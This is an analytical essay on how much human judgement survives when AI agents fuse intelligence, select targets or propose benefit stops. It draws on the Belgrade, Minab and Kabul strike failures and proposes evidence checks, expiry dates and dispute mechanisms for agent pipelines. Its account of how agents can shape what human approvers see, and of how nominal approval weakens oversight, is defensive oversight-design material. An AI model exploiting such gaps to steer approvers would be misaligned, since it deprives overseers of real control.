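The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules. Its policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. In War on the Rocks, an official who worked on the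 2023 text called it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop for each tactical use of force.

That text is still current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days, but no new text was public by the start of December. Senators have meanwhile tried to make the phrase more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes rules that would require weapons to allow people to intervene and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, though the bill does not describe what that judgement would involve.

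Extending the rule to planning would matter because the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and so may well exclude software that merges intelligence and proposes targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating such software as a weapon system. Otherwise the military could satisfy the rule by requiring human judgement only when the weapon is used, after an agent has done most of the choosing.

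### The case for a human at the final decision

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." DefenseScoop reported that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then, and Cooper credited AI tools with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop," according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Both statements put a person at the decision to fire, without specifying what that person had read or how long they had to read it.

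An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* points out. Its publisher, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), promotes the law of war and wants binding prohibitions and restrictions on these weapons. The ICRC also holds that AI should support human decisions on force, because people remain legally responsible for them. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* addresses more directly where human control belongs, arguing that human input in earlier phases can't replace control while the weapon is in use, and that some systems may have to run at human speed.

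Surrender is a good reason to take the final stage before firing seriously. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC includes wounded and surrendering fighters among the people whom anti-personnel autonomous weapons endanger. A fighter may raise his hands seconds before a weapon fires, which neither the analyst who prepared the target folder nor the weapon's designer could have known.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader to defend human decision-making. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling these apart takes an understanding of intent that software lacks. But the strongest counterargument comes from his own worst decision. In Afghanistan in August 2009, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun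 team confirmed it. He authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision was his.

Ramos had the authority to refuse, but every report in front of him supported firing. He believes that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still have made the decision, but after a better check on the evidence. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, makes a similar objection to official talk of the loop, because it sets no minimum for the quality of the person's contribution and leaves out what people did at earlier stages. DiNapoli would establish human control by several means at different stages.

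The case for a final human decision depends partly on the assumption that the person at the end often knows something that earlier stages missed, and acts on it. Armed forces could test this by recording every refusal and the reason for it. The case also depends on a moral view that counting mistakes could not refute, since many people think a human should make the decision to kill even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

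### What an agent leaves for the approver to decide

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic 2026) looks at the work that precedes the commander's decision. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Data fusion comes early in that sequence and combines drone video, radar, intercepted calls and patrol reports into one picture. Older software fused data by rules written or trained in advance. An agent can instead take an order in plain language. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander thinks there is a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. The agent searches the feeds, finds a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes in footage from three cameras, and names a truck.

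The agent has to interpret conflicting readings. If a radar gives a speed of 45 mph and a camera gives 38, it must decide whether they are tracking one vehicle or two. It also has to take initiative in choosing when to task another sensor and when to ask a person. It might recall that tree shade made a vehicle's colour look different last time and go ahead with less certainty than usual. Programmers can write a rule for when it must ask, but a language model will often interpret that rule.

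Davidovic adds that the agent splits the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as its memory grows. Two situations that look alike to an observer can then end differently, and the observer can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

She then proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must be a key part of the ordinary explanation and justification of what happened. Forces usually hit one truck rather than another because of how the evidence looked after analysis. If an agent selected and interpreted that evidence, she argues, the agent's work is the main explanation for the strike, and a person who approves the result adds little to that explanation.

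She compares this to a prosecutor's decision. A police officer reports that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor files the charge. To explain why an innocent man faced trial, people would look first at what the officer left out, although the prosecutor made the final decision.

Davidovic considers two other ways to preserve human judgement. One is to rely on the people who designed and tested the agent, but she thinks they are too far removed from an outcome that depends on goals the agent later set for itself. The other is live supervision, but she doubts that anyone could follow so much processing without a second agent, which would add its own interpretation. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported a related worry about speed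 from critics at a Washington hearing. Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She would stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't work, and put more effort into testing and into hard limits that no language model interprets.

The prosecutor example is persuasive because the officer hid the alibi. If the prosecutor had had access to the whole police file, her failure to read it would be a large part of the explanation. The same is true of a reviewer who can open the agent's discarded reports. They wouldn't need to read thousands of feeds, only the material relevant to one conclusion, especially the evidence against it. An approver may also have a real value judgement to make. One commander will strike and another, given the same facts, will refuse because of the families next door, and that difference is also part of the explanation.

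Commanders have always relied on staff who chose what to show them, so reliance alone can't make approval meaningless. In Davidovic's case, however, no person exercised judgement at the analysis stage. That supports bringing a person back to read the evidence, but it doesn't show that using an agent at that stage always rules out human judgement.

Several of her premises are empirical. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have taken these uses, and says there is no public evidence that her main example, the battle-management system Lattice, runs on such an agent. Whether a person can supervise fusion in real time depends on the volume of data and the interface. Her central premise, that selecting the data largely settles the decision, would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give one group of reviewers the agent's selection and another group the fuller record, then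 compare how often each group approves. The experiment wouldn't settle her standard for what counts as human judgement, which is a philosophical claim.

### Settling the trade-off in advance

Michael Santoro, a management professor, agrees that late approval is weak, but in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he looks for the remedy in the design of the system. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a crew now sees a white van that may contain explosives or furniture. The crew can fail to stop a real threat or kill people who posed none, and a rule that reduces one error will generally increase the other.

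Defenders of the human override say that a soldier can read the van's movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro answers that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can in principle use them too, and that if the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, the override isn't a dependable safeguard. He applies the same reasoning to unfamiliar situations, where a tired operator with seconds to decide may do no better than a model. He therefore argues that people should set a policy on acceptable risk before the fighting, and that the system should apply it consistently. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was drifting and step in then, rather than second-guess single decisions.

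This argument is convincing about the threshold, because a crew sees one van at a time and never sees how many harmless vans a given rule would hit in a year. But Santoro's case against the override assumes that the operator has no more information than the system. Operators sometimes have more, as they did when they twice called off the Mosul strike. Judging proportionality also requires comparing the advantage of a particular attack with the danger to the particular people it threatens, which a general policy for vans can't fully do. And a design error such as a bad threshold affects every van the system sees, while one crew's bad judgement affects one van.

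Whether overrides prevent more harm than they cause is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a planned strike and a ten-second engagement. The relevant evidence includes experiments on automation bias and the performance of models in scenes unlike their training data, where what Santoro describes as possible "in principle" may be far from what happens in practice. Deciding if soldiers should apply one fixed tolerance for civilian deaths or weigh each case is a moral and political question.

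### When the nearest person takes the blame

Moving judgement into design raises the question of who is responsible when a strike goes wrong. Santoro would hold everyone along the chain responsible, but to different degrees. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith bears less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault. Military law already distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing.

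Organisations often simply blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of a system they had little control over. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height lost control. The pilots did make errors, but the focus on those errors drew attention away from the automation that had left them so unprepared.

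Elish's case studies show how blame can settle on the wrong person, but not how often it does. They still give designers good reason to distrust a final approval button, which is easy to add and leaves the log containing the name of whoever pressed it before a failure. A designer can check for this problem in advance by taking a case where the agent is wrong and looking only at what the approver would see. If a careful person would still have approved, the approver can't fairly be held responsible for the mistake.

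Removing the approver doesn't solve the problem, because then there may be nobody to blame. The White House memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable at every level of command. That protects an operator only if investigators trace responsibility up to the person who chose the threshold or accepted a system with known faults.

### An agent that stops benefit payments

A hypothetical agency pays housing benefit to 100,000 households. Its AI agent compares claims with payroll records, looks for undeclared income, and proposes to stop a payment when it finds some. A caseworker approves each stop.

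| Stage | Does it settle whom the outcome affects? | Does it call for a value judgement? | Can anyone undo the result? | Who can fairly answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials set how sure the agent must be | Only in general, by changing the odds for everyone | Yes, between missed overpayments and wrongly stopped ones | They can change the rule, but not the harm it has done | The officials, if they saw the error rates |
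| The agent matches payroll records to claimants | Yes, household by household | A little, when records conflict | Yes, until the payment stops | Nobody, unless a person checks the match |
| The caseworker considers the proposed stop | Partly; they can spare a household | Yes, about illness, children and hardship | Yes | The caseworker, with the records and the power to refuse |
| The payment stops | No, earlier stages have settled it | No | Only partly, since back pay won't reverse an eviction | The agency |

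The officials' threshold deserves more attention than its place in the pipeline suggests. Suppose 2,000 of the households are overpaid. With a low threshold, the agent catches 1,600 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 98,000, which is 980 households. With a high threshold, it catches 1,000 and wrongly flags 98. With the low threshold, it therefore catches 600 more overpayments but puts 882 more innocent households at risk of losing their rent money. A caseworker looking at one file can't see or change that trade-off, so Santoro is right here that somebody has to decide it beforehand.

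Davidovic's concern fits the matching stage. Two women share a name and a date of birth, and the agent attaches one woman's wages to the other's claim. The caseworker's screen shows undeclared income of €1,900 a month and a confidence of 94%, and nothing there looks wrong. A person who saw the two full records side by side could catch the mistake from the different addresses and tax numbers, but the approval screen leaves those out.

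The final decision still has a purpose, because the caseworker may know something the agent doesn't. A claimant may have earned too much last month but now be in hospital, and the caseworker may have learned this from a phone call that never entered the agent's records. Whether to delay stopping the payments is a value judgement about one household. The caseworker can be held responsible for it only if they have permission to refuse and time to think. A caseworker who handles 200 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two and a quarter minutes for each, yet their name will be on the approval when a claimant wrongly loses her home.

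The agency can also make stopping payments less dangerous by writing to the claimant and continuing to pay for 30 days. The woman with the wrong wages on her file can then say that she has never worked for that employer, which she knows better than any reviewer. Some people won't open or understand the letter, so a caseworker should still look at cases where nobody has replied before the money stops. If the agency can do only one review per household, it should do it during those 30 days and show the reviewer both sets of records on screen, next to a question about hardship.

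## Checking the evidence before anything is decided

In the benefits example, the agent wrongly matched two women's records, and the error went unnoticed because no later stage included a check of the match. Two US strikes, almost 27 years apart, went wrong in much the same way. In each case, staff misidentified a building, it passed several reviews as a target, and the people in charge learned of the mistake only after the attack. Both times, somebody in the US government already had the correct information.

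### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo. The CIA proposed a strike on the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. On 7 May, a US bomber crew hit the Chinese embassy instead.

The CIA's director explained the mistake to Congress that July in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). He said the agency had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed exact coordinates for an air strike. An intelligence officer looked for the address on three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997. None of them showed the directorate or the embassy's current location. The officer then used intersection and resection, land-navigation methods that work out an unknown position from known ones. These methods are only approximate,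 and Tenet told Congress that nobody should use them to aim bombs. The building the officer chose was the embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

CIA staff reviewed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The agency rarely assembled a complete target proposal by itself and had no written procedure for doing so. It sent the proposal to the military without any warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate.

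The deputy defence secretary testified on the same day. His statement, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999), lists what the senior officers reviewing targets normally asked: whether the target was legitimate, how destroying it would help, and how to limit other damage. They asked all of this about the directorate and got sound answers, but they didn't normally question how analysts had located a target. Hamre believed they would have done so here if the folder had named the method.

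The database checks failed for a different reason. Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with information that an analyst at the government's mapping agency had put into the database. Tenet called this process circular. A match could show that the coordinates had been copied correctly, but not that they belonged to the right building. Staff also searched for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database still listed it at its old address, about four miles away, so the search missed it. Analysts kept these databases mainly to catalogue targets and gave foreign embassies little attention.

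The right address was available elsewhere. US officials had visited the new embassy several times. A 1997 intelligence report gave the address, but it was mainly about something else, and nobody copied the address into the database. Nobody was looking for an embassy, so nobody consulted the employees who knew where it was.

One officer did doubt the target. He came across the proposal by chance and remembered seeing, a few years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On Tuesday 4 May, he phoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported him, but he left for training without passing it on. He didn't yet know that the building was on the target list. When he got back on Friday afternoon, he learned that it was and that the strike was planned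 for that night. He couldn't reach his first contact, so he raised his doubts with another officer in Naples, who said the aircraft was already on its way. The staff in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate directorate target.

The chairman of the House intelligence committee, whose staff had interviewed the people on both ends of those calls, attributed this to simple miscommunication. The New York Times reported that the CIA's inspector general found the officer's concerns had gone unheeded. Both accounts can be true. The officer's doubt was well founded, but he could act on it only by telephone, and no procedure suspended a target while somebody resolved a question about it. He never suspected that the building was an embassy, but he only needed to establish that nobody had good evidence it was the directorate.

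Almost all of this account comes from the agencies that made the mistake, and it did little to satisfy Chinese officials. But Tenet and Hamre describe failures that embarrassed their own organisations, and the committee questioned some of the staff independently.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Defense One (2026), citing the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, reports that the building was "fenced off" sometime between 2013 and 2016. The US target database still listed it as a military naval facility.

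Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to about 180. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Iranian state media give 168. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. Airwars' range is the best supported because it starts from a list of names, though its researchers worked from outside Iran, which had shut down the internet.

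*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. A US official separately told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years before the strike, but that the information had not reached enough people. The staff who developed the target did not know it was a school.

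Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. His military sources say that people would normally review a planned target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But the New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, and a reviewer who didn't compare it with current pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target listing. If that final review took place, it was well timed but had little chance of catching the error.

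CNN reported in July that officials had bypassed repeated warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking. Two of its sources said senior commanders did so out of "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). It's unclear whether Central Command used the optional vetting step. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that staff also knew the lists of protected sites were out of date, and that cuts to the office responsible for civilian protection had stopped updates to them.

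Some details remain uncertain. In March, one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon's investigation could settle this. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the findings would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

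### The Maven Smart System and its part in the strike

US forces used the Maven Smart System to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The data company Palantir builds the system as part of Project Maven, the programme behind the detection software that US forces used in Somalia. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, described the system as "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*.

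CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of the system. Maven gathers drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the video with yellow boxes, and analysts check the labels. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program. Language models answer questions in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The language model used during the Iran war was Anthropic's Claude. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic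 by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Most of the time saved comes from no longer moving data between systems by hand. Project Maven's founding director said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Putting everybody on the same map prevents copying errors, but it may also give analysts fewer chances to see a different version of the facts.

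Accounts differ on the system's role in Minab. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed the changes or failed to enter them. They said the base was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years, while the military's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Officials who spoke to the New York Times in March also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

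The later account comes from reports about the internal inquiry. In September, according to Khaama Press' Persian-language *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), Bloomberg described a series of failures, beginning with old information that still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. O'Connor, summarizing what officials have told the press, lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

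These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The wrong listing was years older than the war, so Maven did not create it, but over-reliance on AI could still help explain why nobody caught it. Defense One argues that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate each step, and a list of 1,000 targets for one day leaves less time to check each one. But commanders in a hurry can skip checks with any software. "Over-reliance" is also ambiguous. For example, staff might have trusted a suggested list too much, or assumed that the software had already compared old and new pictures, and the remedy would depend on which it was. Finding out would require the record of what Maven displayed for the school and who checked it, and that record is not public.

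Larry Lewis, whose work at CNA supplied much of the evidence on where strikes go wrong, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies the military's current tasks can speed up such errors.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to a September Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. But Maven can't correct the authoritative databases itself. If an analyst sees a flag and drops the target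 but nobody changes the database entry, the building can return on the next list. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will cause more deadly mistakes.

### Several reviews of one record

Most reviewers of the Belgrade target read the same coordinates or the same old address, even though there were three meetings at the CIA, checks at two military headquarters and searches of several databases. The number of reviews therefore doesn't show that the process was thorough. Once a wrong fact is in a shared record, later reviewers who read that record will usually approve it for the same reason earlier ones did.

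Suppose an agent's work contains 100 factual errors. Thirty come from a database that every reviewer uses, and the other 70 are mistakes such as misread numbers, which a careful reviewer catches 80% of the time. One reviewer misses 44 errors in total. A second, equally careful reviewer reduces that to about 33, and a third to about 31, but adding reviewers can't reduce it below 30. Replacing the second and third reviewers with a source that has a different origin and exposes 80% of all errors, including those in the database, leaves about nine. In general, if a share *s* of the errors is in the common source and each of *n* reviewers catches a share *p* of the rest, the share they miss is *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches *s* as *n* grows.

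The numbers are invented, and real reviewers differ from one another more than this. Someone who happens to have visited an embassy may catch an error in the database, but a procedure can't depend on having that person among the reviewers. In Belgrade, the people who knew the embassy's address never saw the target.

Two sources are independent for a given fact if an error in one doesn't make the same error in the other more likely. Having different names or owners isn't enough. In the coverage of Minab, for example, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Consortium News both report the ignored warnings, but both took the story from CNN, so the three articles count as one source. Even the Los Angeles Times and Associated Press accounts of the 2019 note could come from the same anonymous official.

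An agent can easily collect several copies of the same evidence. A search may return five pages that all repeat one press release, or a company dashboard may take its figures from a spreadsheet the agent already read. A second language model that reviews the agent's conclusion can catch a misreading, but if both models read the same outdated page, their agreement is no evidence that the page is right. To check whether sources are independent, the agent has to trace each claim back to the person who observed the fact or the instrument that recorded it.

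A search that finds no problems is reassuring only if the records searched are complete and current. Staff checking the Belgrade target found no protected sites nearby and were reassured, but their list was incomplete. An agent makes the same mistake if it finds no conflicts in an old calendar and concludes that everyone is free. A serious decision should rest on positive evidence of what is true now, such as a recent picture of the building or a reply from the person, rather than on the absence of an objection.

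### Building the check for an agent

An evidence check belongs after the agent has drawn conclusions from what it read and before it starts to compare courses of action. Tenet described how the mistaken location "took on the mantle of fact" once nobody had questioned it. By the time senior officers were discussing how useful the strike would be, they were talking about the directorate and no longer about the building. People who review an agent's finished plan are in the same position, because they tend to ask about the plan's merits. This is a practical reason to check early, apart from the moral case for putting human judgement at that point.

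A reviewer can't check everything the agent has read, so the check should cover the decisive facts, those that would change the decision if they were false. To find them, the designer or the agent can suppose each fact is false and see whether the proposal still makes sense. At Minab, the decision depended on what the building was being used for at the time, but not on its exact height.

Imagine a company that asks an agent to delete cloud servers nobody uses any more. One of them, which the company calls Atlas, once ran a website project. The inventory still lists it under that project, although the payroll team has since taken it over. On 1 December 2026, the agent proposes to treat Atlas as unused, and the reviewer sees this:

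| Decisive fact | Source, and when somebody last observed the fact | Second source | Good until | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The website project has ended | Project register; the manager closed the project in March 2024 | The contractor's final invoice, April 2024 | Somebody reopens the project | The sources agree |
| Nobody uses Atlas | Inventory; a technician checked in June 2023 | Connection log for November 2026: payroll software connects every Friday | One week after the last check | The sources conflict |
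| A backup could restore Atlas | Backup schedule, set up in 2022 | None; nobody has tried restoring it | 30 days after a successful test | Unsupported |

Without the second source and the dates, all three facts would look fine, and a reviewer could read the agent's reasoning carefully and find no fault in it. The inventory lists the server under a finished project, the register confirms that the project is finished, and the schedule lists a backup.

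The entry should also record how the source got the fact, as Hamre suggested for target folders. "Location: 44.8° north, 20.4° east" looks precise whether an analyst measured it or estimated it from a street map. Similarly, "owner: website team" could come from a technician's inspection or from a guess somebody typed to fill an empty box. A language model can also supply a fact from its training without looking it up. Such a fact has no source or date, so the check should treat it as unsupported until the agent finds a source.

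The reviewer needs to be able to open the sources, because the agent's summary of them may be wrong too. The agent should have an explicit instruction to look for evidence against its conclusion, because it can easily satisfy a rule requiring a second source by searching until it finds one that agrees. For Atlas, the agent should look for anyone who still connects to the server. If sources conflict, the pipeline should stop until somebody finds out why. It shouldn't go with the majority, because four copies of an old inventory would then outweigh one current log.

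In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues coded, agents rarely responded to contradictions, which is a good reason to show such conflicts to a person. Those runs don't show how often agents rely on out-of-date sources, and an old page can be wrong without anything else in the run contradicting it. A team would have to use its own records to measure how often this happens, for instance by drawing 200 facts at random from those the agent has used and checking whether each is true now.

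### Expiry dates

The Belgrade record was wrong from the start because the directorate was never in that building, whereas the label on the Minab school was correct until the building changed. A second source can catch either kind of error, but an expiry date is most useful for records that were once correct, because their age is the only visible sign that they may be wrong.

The right date depends on how fast facts of that kind change. If a share *r* of them changes each year, the chance that one has changed after *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ, assuming that changes are equally likely at any time. If 10% of a company's servers change owners each year, the three-and-a-half-year-old inventory entry for Atlas has a 31% chance of being out of date. The company would have to check ownership about every five weeks to keep that chance below 1%. It may accept a longer interval for a server it can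 restore in an hour and require a check on the same day for one it can't.

An entry's age has to be counted from when somebody last observed the fact. Databases often show when a person last edited the entry, and the two dates are easy to confuse. An employee who corrects a spelling mistake in the Atlas entry gives it today's date without learning anything about who uses the server. Reviews can also make old information look current. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, and if each review had counted as a renewal, the entry would have looked fresh in 2026. Only a new observation, such as a recent picture or a current log, should renew an entry.

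When a fact expires between the evidence check and the act, the agent should fetch it again. If the fact has changed, the work goes back to the evidence check, even if somebody has since approved the plan. Otherwise, the agent doesn't need to involve the reviewer. The military reviews planned targets in the last day or two before a strike for the same reason, and this review works only if somebody obtains new information.

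### Sending corrections to the right record

A 1997 report gave the embassy's new address, and an analyst identified the Minab school in 2019. Neither correction reached the database that targeting staff relied on. More intelligence gathering would not have helped much with this failure, because government analysts had already found the correct information.

Agent pipelines lose corrections just as easily. Suppose the reviewer tells the agent that payroll uses Atlas. The agent leaves the server alone, but the correction is recorded only in that conversation's log, and the inventory still lists the website team as the owner. Next month a new run reads the inventory and again proposes deleting Atlas, and the reviewer may be somebody else. Some agents also save notes for later tasks, and those notes can still list the old owner after somebody has fixed the inventory.

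When a reviewer rejects a fact, the correction has to be made in the record the fact came from and in any copies the agent keeps. Letting every reviewer, or the agent itself, rewrite the inventory would create new risks, since corrections can be wrong and an attacker could plant them. It is safer to mark the entry as disputed immediately, which stops any agent from acting on it, and have the record's owner confirm the change. The company can then measure how long disputes stay open. If the number of open disputes keeps growing, the agent is probably reading records that nobody maintains.

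People outside the review also need a way to dispute an entry. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had no role in choosing it. If he had been able to mark the location as disputed on 4 May, the strike would have had to wait until somebody resolved the dispute, and his absence for training wouldn't have mattered. For Atlas, a payroll clerk who hears about the clean-up should be able to do the same by sending a message. Some of these disputes will be mistaken, and each will cause a delay. A delay does little harm when the action is deleting a server, but it is harder to accept when the target is a missile launcher that may move within minutes.

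It must also be hard to proceed when someone disputes the evidence. If CNN's sources are right, people did warn that the intelligence for Iran was old, and commanders went ahead anyway to keep the target lists on schedule. If a busy manager can skip an evidence check, the check is only advisory. Skipping it may be justified in some emergencies, but then the log should record who skipped it, which fact was unverified and why the decision couldn't wait.

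### Which facts are worth a second source

These checks take time, and most of the facts they check are correct. Hamre told Congress that US forces struck more than 900 targets in the Yugoslav campaign and that the embassy was the only one misidentified during target development. If checking a second source had taken 20 minutes per target, staff would have spent about 300 hours to catch one error. That would have been worthwhile to avoid bombing an embassy, but not to catch one wrong hotel in 900 bookings. Hamre was speaking two months after the bombing, when 14 of the 30 cases of unintended damage were still unexplained, so the true number of such errors may have been higher.

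He suggested applying stricter standards where a mistake is easier to make. An oil refinery is large and easy to recognise in a photograph, but an office building in a city looks like its neighbours, so identifying it depends on the label somebody has attached to it. Agents deal with both kinds of fact. An agent can read the size of a file directly, so a second source would add little. But it can't tell from a server who depends on it, or from a name whether two records belong to the same person. Facts like these should have a second source whenever the next steps could do serious harm, and the agent can do most of the searching. The reviewer then needs to check only the conflicts, the expired entries and a random sample of the facts on which the sources agree.

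## Approving the plan

An agent can have every fact right and still draw the wrong conclusion, misunderstand what the user wants, or choose a poor way to get it. An evidence check covers only the facts, and action approval covers only a single act. A person reviewing the plan can look for all three errors, because the plan connects the facts to a course of action.

Suppose the user who wants to go to Lisbon has confirmed that the opening session is on Tuesday at 14:00. The agent proposes a flight that lands at 11:00 that day. When the user reads the plan, they realise that they also have to put up a poster by 10:00, which they never mentioned, and that flying on Monday evening would cost only €40 more. They wouldn't have noticed either problem from checking the date or from seeing a request to pay €410.

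### Eight hours watching one car

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid organisation, Nutrition & Education International. US forces believed he was about to attack the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans three days earlier.

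General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of Central Command, described the day at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Some of it matched what the drones were seeing and some conflicted with it. A white Corolla came up repeatedly in the intelligence. Other intelligence pointed to a compound where ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, was supposedly planning attacks. As many as six drones watched the compound, and at 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there. The team followed it for the rest of the day, although Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

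Central Command's investigation records how analysts interpreted what they saw. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes 66 partly redacted pages of the investigation that the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt et al., 2022) compares the military's interpretations with what reporters later found.

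| What analysts saw | How they read it | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla stopped at the suspect compound | The car in the intelligence reports | Ahmadi's car at his boss's home |
| Somebody collected a bag | Explosives, because the airport bomber had used a black backpack | The boss's laptop |
| The car took an "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid cameras, as ISIS-K instructs | Errands and lifts for colleagues |
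| Men loaded the boot "gingerly" | More explosives | Water containers |
| A man shut the gate behind the car | An accomplice | Somebody at Ahmadi's home letting him in |
| A large fireball followed the missile | Proof of a bomb in the car | A propane tank |

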